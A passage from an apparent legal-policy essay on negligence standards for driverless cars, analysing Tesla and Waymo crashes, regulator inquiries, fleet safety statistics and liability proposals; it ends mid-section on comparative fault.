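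On most of the authorities above, Tesla's engineers should have foreseen a person on the road after a crash. Hardly any driver has met a 71-year-old directing traffic on a motorway at sunset, but people get out of their cars after a crash and others stop to help them, which Cardozo regarded as a matter of course a century ago. The glare was also foreseeable, because the drivers who had just crashed had faced it too. The decision not to prosecute does not settle the civil standard of care, and glare excuses a careful driver only briefly, if at all. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. If machines were held to a higher standard than human drivers, its engineers would have to explain why a car that could have carried radar could detect no more than its driver.

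NHTSA opened a federal inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, including Story's. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, saw a change of approach. The agency's earlier Autopilot inquiry had put "the onus on the driver rather than the car", he told Krisher (2024), in *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. On 18 March 2026 the agency, which had by then counted nine crashes, upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

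Tesla's software has a feature that is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, this feature did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported Story's death to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

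The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026. In it, NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common", raises the possibility that drivers did not know the system was impaired, and demands background on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has not found a defect. If its description of the weather is right, Tesla would struggle to call the conditions in Rimrock unforeseeable, and the only remaining dispute would be whether it should have foreseen the woman in the road.

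### Phoenix, 2023

Two weeks after Story's death, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup, angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane, when a Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo wrote in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions.

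The towed pickup was not travelling the way it faced, which is unusual for a vehicle. A human driver who had never seen this would still have noticed that the pickup was moving behind the truck and kept clear of it, so the Waymo would fail the human standard. Waymo describes the towing as improper, so the conduct was not purely lawful. But a lorry carrying a wide load at an angle, with a permit, might have confused the software in the same way.

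The second collision is more interesting because it supports Keating's remark that software fails again whenever the same conditions recur. Waymo's engineers began sending out a fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished updating the fleet on 12 January. The recall followed in February. It was the company's first and covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*.

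It would be harsh to say that Waymo should have learned from the first collision in time to prevent the second. The precautions it could reasonably take depended on how long it had. Within minutes, it might have told nearby cars to avoid that street. Within a day or two, it could have instructed the fleet to keep well away from towed vehicles. A tested software change took longer. A court that asks only whether Waymo had fixed the software would miss the simpler precautions, which were the only ones available in the weeks before the last car received its update.

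### Rare for a driver, routine for a fleet

Suppose an odd event, such as a badly towed pickup, occurs once in every 10 million miles of driving. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 6% chance of ever meeting it. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the fleet would meet it about once every five weeks. The event is therefore a regular operating condition for the company, even though it is a remote possibility for any one driver.

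NHTSA has reasoned this way itself. That month it opened an investigation based on a single media report that a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency cited the fleet's mileage as one reason to think that similar earlier incidents were very likely.

A manufacturer could argue that the law should not add up risk across a fleet, because each pedestrian faces the same small danger whether the fleet has ten cars or ten thousand, and a rule based on totals would punish a company for growing. *Bolton v. Stone* offers some support, since the judges considered one cricket ground and not all the grounds in England. But if one company had owned a thousand such grounds, it would have expected about 200 balls in the road each year, and Lord Reid probably would not have let it ignore them.

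Learned Hand, the judge in the tug case, later proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If one in five of these rare encounters causes a $200,000 injury, the expected loss is $40,000 per encounter. For the individual driver that comes to about $52 a year, which would justify almost no special preparation. For the fleet it is roughly $400,000 a year, so a $300,000 improvement to the software would pay for itself within a year. The fleet total is the right figure for judging a design decision, because the company makes that decision once for all its cars. The size of the fleet should not affect the judgment of how a particular car drove past a particular person.

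A company with a large fleet also loses the excuse of surprise sooner. American courts often admit evidence of earlier, substantially similar accidents to show that a company knew of a danger. Waymo's monitoring can alert its engineers to one car's mistake, and from then on the company is on notice for every copy of the software.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States commonly encounter school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out, and must generally stop because children may cross in front of the bus. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what others intended to do. Once the release was in wide use, the software in some cars that had stopped for a bus wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and the cars drove on to get out of its way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains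 Waymo's own account, lists 3,067 cars with the defect. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It updated every car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils were boarding and leaving buses. In an email to the company, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, cited the district's count of 19 incidents and asked whether Waymo had complied with the request. The district was asking for a temporary operating limit, which was unusually easy to apply because school timetables are public.

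At 7.55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. Comparing the Waymo with the other drivers on that road would therefore excuse it, but a careful and competent driver would have remained stopped.

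On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem, on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified occurred after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and still has to establish what caused the later incidents.

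If a Waymo car ever injures a child while passing a stopped school bus, the causes of the earlier incidents will matter. The software error of 2025 and the remote assistant's wrong answer in January were different faults. Under a narrow description the second was new, and Waymo could argue that fixing the first gave it no warning of the second. The child's parents would describe both as driving past a stopped school bus, and Waymo has known since the autumn of 2025 that its cars might do that.

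## One collision judged by each standard: Santa Monica, January 2026

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car did injure a schoolchild, although no school bus was involved. At about 8.30 on the morning of Friday 23 January 2026, the car hit a nine-year-old girl crossing 24th Street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. No court appears to have ruled on the collision, but enough is public to judge it by each standard.

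According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report dated 3 March, the Waymo was empty. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street, turned left and headed north. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved towards the front of her car and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the impact. The day was clear and the road was dry. The Waymo hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

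Police said the student crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That doesn't make the crossing itself illegal, because California's ban on crossing mid-block applies only between intersections with traffic signals, and the Pearl Street intersection has a stop sign. She still had to yield to any car that was dangerously close, and she evidently didn't.

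According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, before contact. Waymo added that, by its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, and it called the difference a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

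### What investigators are asking

NHTSA's defects office opened an inquiry on 28 January. The agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the vicinity. The agency is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" in those surroundings. It is also examining how Waymo intends the system to behave in and around school zones at drop-off and pick-up times, whether it keeps to the posted limits, and what it did after the impact. In a later letter, whose questions Waymo reproduced in its reply, the agency asked how the company identifies and maps school zones, how it determines their speed limits, and whether its approach varies by location.

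In NHTSA's summary, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a line of cars waiting at a stop sign. Drivers expect people to get out of double-parked cars, but they have less reason to expect anyone to get out of a car waiting at a junction, except perhaps outside a school at half past eight.

Neither inquiry appears to have finished by early December 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026), updated in April, still listed the collision as under investigation, and no final report seems to have followed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimated that the final report on the school bus inquiry would take 12 to 24 months. On that timetable, the Santa Monica report would appear in 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB has no enforcement powers, as Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless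 Cars Enter More Cities*, so of the two agencies only NHTSA could press Waymo into a recall.

### How Waymo's model driver reacts

The 14 mph figure evidently comes from NIEON, Waymo's model of an always attentive human. Older methods gave drivers fixed reaction times: about 0.7 seconds for an event they expect, 1.25 for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights, and 1.5 for a surprise such as a person stepping out. But real reaction times depend heavily on how a scene develops. NIEON therefore treats a reaction as a change of belief, and analysts work out its timing in four steps:

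1. They write down what the driver would have expected (the car ahead will keep going) and the surprising alternative (it is braking hard).
2. They start the clock at the first visible evidence against the expectation. Brake lights count only if they are surprising, so a car slowing for an obvious red light does not start the clock.
3. They mark the moment when the evidence becomes conclusive. For a car ahead, this is when its image is growing in the driver's view at 0.05 radians per second.
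4. They call the time between those two moments the ramp-up time, and calculate the response time in seconds as 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

Waymo's researchers fitted that formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near misses recorded by cameras in volunteers' cars. All the drivers were unimpaired and looking at the road. The formula gives a reaction time of 0.63 seconds if the evidence arrives all at once, and about 1.6 seconds if it takes two seconds to build up. Waymo has fitted similar models to other kinds of conflict, and when a child runs out from behind an SUV, the evidence presumably arrives almost all at once. Once the modelled driver reacts, braking increases over roughly a quarter of a second to 8.3 metres per second squared. The model can also swerve.

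This human driver reacts quickly by the older standard. A driver with the 1.5-second reaction time assumed for the photographer would probably have hit the girl at the full 17 mph, before braking.

NIEON's weakness is that it measures only collision avoidance, the emergency braking or swerving at the end of a conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues distinguish this from conflict avoidance, which means keeping out of trouble by slowing, leaving space and allowing for hidden areas. The modelled human starts with the robotaxi's speed and position at the moment the conflict begins. When Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, simulated 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the Waymo system prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10, but both entered each conflict at the speed Waymo's software had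 chosen. In Santa Monica, the modelled human was likewise already doing 17 mph when the girl appeared.

The result also depends on what the modelled human expects. Surprise is a gap between expectation and evidence, so a driver who already thinks a child may run out will be less surprised when one does. According to *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), response time makes little sense for people who slow down in anticipation. NIEON therefore has no response to time if the driver eased off half a block earlier. Analysts have to decide what the driver expected, and it would be generous to assume a clear road beside a line of cars outside a school. Waymo's statement gave the 14 mph figure but not the expectation or starting moment used to calculate it.

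*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can also make the model stricter or more lenient by changing its response time, which is much like choosing a percentile of human drivers. That is reasonable for a company testing its own product, but in court the two sides would argue over the response time, and the injured person's expert would need access to the settings.

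### Koopman's objection

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that the comparison with NIEON omits the part of driving that matters most here, which is whether the computer should have been more cautious before the child came into view. He writes that a young child appearing between vehicles during drop-off is not an exotic event but "a Friday at school dropoff." In a footnote, he adds that it is unclear how a pedestrian could emerge from behind an SUV other than suddenly.

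He also said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers react faster than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records. He thought a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

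A tool that could address the objection already existed. Researchers at Waymo and the Delft University of Technology had described it in a preprint in June 2025, seven months before the collision, and Waymo (2026) announced it in June 2026 as ReD, short for Reference Driver. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also simulates how the driver's beliefs change as a scene unfolds, how the driver copes with uncertainty about other people, and which manoeuvre the driver picks. Waymo says ReD can represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. It describes ReD as a benchmark of a careful, competent human driver, which is close to the wording of the British and UN rules.

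Running ReD from the corner of Pearl Street, with the queue and the children included, would produce a far more useful figure than 14 mph, but Waymo announced the model without giving such a figure. Outsiders could try using the research code, which Waymo offers under a non-commercial licence, but they would need the car's recordings. Waymo also has a stake in the result. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the preprint behind ReD, discloses that four of its contributors worked for Waymo and that the company paid Delft for part of the research.

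### How much slower was slow enough?

The arithmetic below gives a rough sense of how strong Koopman's objection is. It uses only the three speeds that Waymo published, so it does not reconstruct the collision.

Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²). If it had braked from the same point and just as hard, but from 15.9 mph or less, about 1 mph slower, it would have stopped before reaching the girl.

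The human in Waymo's model needs a larger margin. A fall from 17 mph to 14 mph uses up only 93 of the 253, so that driver brakes over little more than a third of the distance. At 7 metres per second squared, this corresponds to starting about 0.3 seconds after the Waymo did. Applying the same delay at other speeds gives these results:

| Speed on approach | Impact speed with the Waymo's reaction | Impact speed with the modelled human's reaction |
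|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

On these figures, the Waymo, braking from 17 mph, hit the girl about as hard as an attentive human braking from 13 mph would have, so its quicker reaction made up for roughly 4 mph of extra speed. An attentive human would have missed her only if driving slower than 12 mph.

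These calculations leave out a lot, most importantly the timing of her run. She was almost past the car when it hit her, so she might have got clear if it had arrived slightly later. A car that approached at 16.2 mph would still have been moving when it reached the same spot, but it would have arrived about a seventh of a second later. A child running at 3 metres per second covers about 40 centimetres in that time. A car that had gone slowly all the way from the corner would also have been several feet further back when she appeared. Both effects suggest that 15.9 mph is too strict a limit. But a car doing 25 mph might have driven past before she stepped out.

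Courts generally disregard the luck of being in a particular place at a particular moment. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree blew down on a speeding tram in Pennsylvania. The court did not treat the speeding as a cause of the accident, because it had only brought the tram to that place at that moment. By the same reasoning, Waymo could not defend its speed by pointing out that a faster car would have missed her. Her lawyers could rely on the car's inability to stop in time, but not on its having turned the corner a few seconds too soon.

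The calculation also assumes that the car would have seen her from the same distance at any speed, that she would not have noticed the car and stopped, and that the contact speed was exactly 6 mph, though Waymo says it was lower.

With the same braking force, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 12 feet, so the car would have started braking some 28 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone, little more than a second after leaving it. Gentle acceleration could take it from 15 mph to 17 mph in that distance, so it may have obeyed both limits. The NTSB has not yet published the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone.

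### The average driver

Waymo compares well with the average driver, who may be looking at a phone and may lawfully go faster than 17 mph. A driver going 20 mph with the modelled human's reactions would have hit the girl at about 18 mph, and a distracted driver might not have braked at all. Waymo's defenders on social media mostly argued this way, and Changing Lanes accepts that they were almost certainly right about the impact speeds.

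Even this verdict could change with more evidence. Footage from the school's surveillance camera, which the NTSB has used, may show how fast other drivers passed the queue that morning. If most parents were driving past at 10 mph, the Waymo was going faster than the local average, and its quick reaction made up for only part of the extra speed.

### The careful driver

Here a jury would have to decide how fast a careful driver would have gone past that queue. If jurors compared the danger each driver posed to the girl, the dividing line would be about 13 mph. An attentive human driving at that speed would have hit her as gently as the Waymo did, and a slower one would have put her in less danger.

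Her lawyers would prefer to split the question, as negligence law ordinarily does. Jurors would first decide what speed was careful, then whether this car, with its own brakes and reactions, would have hit her at that speed. She would then win if a careful speed was 15 mph, which had been the legal limit 40 feet earlier. Waymo could reply that a driver who reacts sooner can safely go faster, so 17 mph in its car is as careful as 13 mph in anyone else's. There is some logic in this, but young drivers do much the same when they rely on their quick reflexes to drive faster. The Wisconsin court that judged Cavallino, the lorry driver, expected skilled people to use their skill in taking care, and nothing in its reasoning allows them to leave a smaller safety margin because they are skilled.

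Waymo would probably lose, because children were about, a crossing guard was on duty and cars were double-parked. That could change if the recordings showed that all of this was around the corner on Pearl Street and that the pavement beside the queue was empty, though it would still count against Waymo that the car had left the front of the school only moments before. Its case would be much weaker if a sensor had detected the open door or the girl before she emerged.

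### The professional and the good machine

Waymo's driving is harder to defend under a professional standard, because professionals such as bus drivers learn to expect children near schools. Hindsight, the usual worry when judging professionals, is of little concern here because, as Changing Lanes points out, every experienced driver recognises the cues. A transport company's training manual, or evidence of how local bus drivers pass that school, could establish what speed a professional would have driven.

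If the car is judged as a machine, faster braking would have helped little, so the dispute would be about its speed, which a better design could easily have lowered. Slowing from 17 mph to 12 mph along a 300-foot block adds about five seconds, and a company with a map and a school timetable knows when to do it. Blad reports that Atlanta's school district, like Austin's, had gone further and asked Waymo not to offer rides during drop-off and pick-up. Waymo would therefore probably fail this test too. It could still win by showing that slower cars provoke dangerous overtaking, or that its software did slow for the school and 17 mph was the result of careful testing. Its answers to NHTSA about mapping school zones may contain such evidence. Evidence that a rival's system took the same block at 10 mph would count heavily against Waymo.

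### Strict liability

Under strict liability, Waymo would have to pay whatever a careful driver would have done. The girl's injuries were minor, so the payout would be modest, but she would also avoid the expense of proving negligence. A single expert report on braking and school zones could cost more than she lost. French law would compensate a nine-year-old for her injuries unless she had deliberately sought them. California has no such rule for robotaxis, so she would need to prove negligence or a defect. If a strict rule allowed a reduction for the victim's carelessness, her age would matter as much as her dash into the road.

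The verdict would be in doubt only if the car had already stopped and she had run into it, because a court would then have to decide whether a stationary car had caused the collision. Waymo itself says the car was still moving, at under 6 mph.

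## Whether a better overall record excuses a single failure

Under most of those tests Waymo would probably owe the girl something, although its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Its defenders find that perverse. By the company's figures, its cars had been in about 180 crashes that injured somebody by June 2026, and human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 1,020. The defenders argue that a court that finds the car negligent in one of the 180 is condemning a driver that avoided about 840 others.

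The careful human driver used for comparison is also imaginary. Real drivers get tired, glance at a phone or misjudge a gap, and anybody who drove 270 million miles would fall below the standard many times. If damages keep driverless cars off some streets, worse drivers will make those trips. Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety officials, wants driverless cars judged by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by one incident.

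### Waymo's record to June 2026

The newest comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The first two rows of counts below are rounded estimates based on Waymo's published rates and reductions.

| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
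| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, with a cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury, in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. The human rate comes from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure, because researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Seven pedestrian crashes is a small count, but the 95% interval for the reduction, which accounts only for chance, runs from about 84% to 97%.

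The choice of benchmark affects the measured reduction in injuries more than chance does. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. A negligence court would want a comparison with attentive, sober drivers, but Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to work out their crash rate.

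An earlier study by the company's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In the newer data, injury crashes of that kind are down 96%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has checked the company's claim by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written accounts of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

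The sample is too small to show much about the risk to people outside cars. It contains one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, and the interval for cyclists runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. About half of the 64 Waymos were empty, which lowers the injury rate because nobody inside could be hurt.

A third method uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven models. Swiss Re, the reinsurer that did this work with Waymo, included the second comparison because new cars come with automatic emergency braking. A robotaxi could look better than the average car merely because the average car is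 old.

Waymo's cars almost certainly crash less than the average driver on the same streets, because three methods with different weaknesses gave the same result. This finding does not extend to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data.

### Geistfeld's proposal

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed a legal rule based on the fleet argument in 2017. Because a single operating system drives every car in a fleet, he argues that a crash that happens while the software is working as designed results from a way of driving that all the cars share, with no individual lapse for a jury to examine. He would therefore judge that way of driving by the performance of the whole fleet, whatever the circumstances of the particular crash. The manufacturer would meet its duty to design reasonably safe software if testing before sale showed that the fleet was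 at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

Some crashes would remain, and the manufacturer would have to warn buyers about them. Geistfeld suggests doing this by disclosing the yearly premium for insuring the car, which insurers would calculate from the fleet's record. NHTSA would set the rules, so a company would know before launch how many miles to test, on which roads and in what conditions. It would also require software updates after sale. *Where Tech Meets Tort* (2023) gives the example of a car that hits a black cat on a black road, after which an update teaches the whole fleet to avoid others like it. In most states, a company that followed the federal rules would have met its tort duties, and in the other states the rules would override claims that demanded more.

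Manufacturers would still be liable for broken hardware, programming errors and hacking. They would also be liable for inadequate designs or warnings, and for designing a car that treated bystanders worse than customers.

The scheme has real advantages. Companies could predict their liability, a specialist agency would set the threshold, and jurors with hindsight would not.

The woman with the trolley would fare badly under this approach, though. Nothing in the taxi was broken. If a court called the taxi's mislabelling of her trolley a programming error, the manufacturer would be strictly liable. But she could not point to a faulty line of code, so a court would more likely treat the mistake as part of the normal performance of a working system. Her design claim would then fail if the fleet was twice as safe as human drivers. A failure-to-warn claim would probably not help her either, because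 the warning would have gone to whoever bought the taxi. Her remaining hope would be to show that the company had taken less care over pedestrians than over its passengers.

Geistfeld's views may carry some weight in future cases because he is the reporter (lead drafter) for the American Law Institute's principles on civil liability for AI, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project's advisers were due to meet to discuss a draft in June 2026.

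### One act towards one victim

Koopman and Widen agree that driverless cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, a condition the German ethics commission called a positive balance of risks. They think this condition is necessary but far from sufficient, and they add others, three of which are relevant to unusual behaviour.

Koopman and Widen argue that risk should not shift on to vulnerable people, even if the overall record improves. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept such a fleet, and the British draft principles also rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. On the evidence so far, Waymo has not shifted risk on to pedestrians or cyclists as a whole. But its published table does not break pedestrians down further, so we cannot tell from it whether risk has shifted on to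 other groups Koopman and Widen list, such as road workers, people with disabilities and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing.

They also want companies to follow industry safety standards, partly because a safety record takes so long to build. At the U.S. rate they use, one death per 74 million miles, 271 million miles of driving would result in fewer than four deaths, too few to establish much about fatal crashes. Following the standards gives some reason to expect a company's vehicles to be safe before there is enough data to show it.

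The condition that matters most in court is that the car must not drive negligently in the individual case. Somebody who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide." A surgeon who loses one patient in a thousand, when his colleagues lose five, is still liable if he leaves a swab in a patient, because her claim concerns what he did to her. Judge Cardozo, who wrote the rescue decision, held in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) that a plaintiff must show a wrong to herself and cannot rely on carelessness towards somebody else. By the same logic, a defendant cannot defeat her claim by showing that he took care with other people.

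American rules of evidence have a similar effect. In a civil case, a defendant generally cannot prove that he drove carefully on the day by calling witnesses to a lifetime of careful driving. He may, however, prove a habit, meaning a regular response to a specific situation, such as always stopping at a particular level crossing. Software responds to a given situation about as regularly as any driver can, so a company might well try to prove habit. It would then have to show how its cars respond to people pushing trolleys past scaffolding, and its overall crash rate per mile would not be enough.

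Geistfeld could reply that the surgeon analogy fails here because a surgeon's slip departs from how he normally operates, whereas the taxi's mistake is how it normally drives. But that seems to make the company's position worse. Consistency doesn't excuse a motorist who rolls through every stop sign, and a jury can judge the taxi's few seconds of driving in the same way.

The fleet's safety is relevant to a design claim in one way. In American law, a plaintiff's alternative design fails if it would have introduced other dangers as great as the one it removed. If slowing beside every unidentified object would cause more harm through rear-end collisions than it prevented, the company should win, and fleet data could prove it. But evidence that the fleet is safe now doesn't show whether the change would have made it less safe.

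Ordinary damages already reward safety, because a company that hits fewer people pays less. If every injury crash cost $200,000 and Waymo paid for all 180 or so, including those that other people caused, it would owe about 13 cents a mile. Human drivers who paid the same sum for only half of their crashes would owe about 38 cents a mile. The complaint that liability punishes the safer driver is stronger against punitive damages, or against an order that takes a whole fleet off the road after one bad crash and sends its passengers back to human drivers. Koopman and Widen note that courts weigh a person's history when they set a penalty, and a fleet's record could fairly count there too.

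### What a clean record proves about rare encounters

Even as evidence of how well a fleet handles odd behaviour, a crash rate per mile is weak. Suppose a fleet has passed somebody pushing a trolley in the road *n* times and has never hit one. If each encounter carries the same chance *p* of a collision, and the encounters are independent, the chance of so clean a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 0.05:

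(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If a company's cars encounter 300 people with trolleys and hit none of them, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, so the company cannot rule out that its cars would hit one such person in every hundred.

Three hundred encounters is also a generous assumption. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles, like the badly towed pickup in the earlier example, would have come up about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if the cars had handled all 27 perfectly, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be about 10%. Reaching 300 encounters would take three billion miles, or about 14 more years of driving at the pace of early 2026, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

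A high failure rate on such an event would barely change the overall rate. Suppose the cars injured somebody in one of every five of these encounters, and human drivers did so in one of every hundred. Waymo's rate would rise by 0.02 injury crashes per million miles, from 0.67 to 0.69. The reduction against human drivers would still round to 82%, even though the cars would injure somebody in these encounters twenty times as often as human drivers.

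Software updates make the problem worse. Strictly, *n* should count only encounters with the software now in use, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that a good record may not last if an update introduces a major safety problem. Waymo's trouble with school buses in 2025 began with a new release. Most of the software's abilities surely carry over from one version to the next, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

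The bound also depends on how broadly one describes the encounter. If the category is "pedestrian near the kerb", a fleet has millions of encounters and a very tight bound, but most of those pedestrians are commuters, and people pushing trolleys barely affect the result. If the category is "woman with a trolley beside scaffolding at dusk", *n* may be zero.

The arithmetic also weakens the case of the fleet's critics. One collision in 300 encounters is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 54, so Adkins is right that a single incident is poor evidence of how safe a system is. But a negligence claim doesn't need evidence of the system's overall safety, because the plaintiff is not trying to prove a collision rate.

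### The missing data

To find out whether driverless cars are worse than people at handling odd behaviour, researchers would need to know how often the cars encounter it. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in a 2026 paper that the public crash reports lack measures of exposure such as miles driven. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage each month, by place and by whether a human was supervising. They also ask for a single record per crash, standard codes for damage and injury, and an end to fully redacted accounts. These requests are sensible, and meeting them would let outsiders check the overall crash rates of Waymo's competitors for the first time.

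Per-mile safety records would not be enough to judge how vehicles handle rare behaviour. Companies would have to count encounters by type (people on foot in the carriageway, people directing traffic after a crash, towed vehicles) and by software version. They would also have to report near misses, such as hard braking or passing within a metre, since these are far more common than collisions. An independent body should define the types in advance, or each company will choose the ones that make its record look good. Comparable data on human drivers would be even harder to collect, because a motorist who steers round a woman with a trolley leaves no record. Roadside cameras could record such encounters at a few sites.

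To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, engineers need 3,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet might take decades to meet that many on the road, but a test track could stage them in weeks. The encounters must differ from one another, though. If the same dummy pushes the same trolley past the same scaffolding 3,000 times in the same light, the engineers will learn little after the first few runs.

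## How comparative fault divides the loss

Jurors who find the company liable must decide how much the injured person receives, even if the company's fleet has a good record. If several people contributed to the injury, possibly including the victim, jurors must also divide the loss. Under comparative fault, they assign each party a percentage of the fault and reduce the award by the victim's own percentage. The standard of care therefore affects the size of the company's share as well as whether it has one.

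In the case of the woman with the trolley, suppose that the scaffolder closed the pavement without fencing off a walkway in the road, and that she walked with her back to the traffic when she could have faced it. Jurors put her loss at $200,000 and assign 70% of the fault to the taxi's operator, 20% to the scaffolder and 10% to her.

### One loss under different rules

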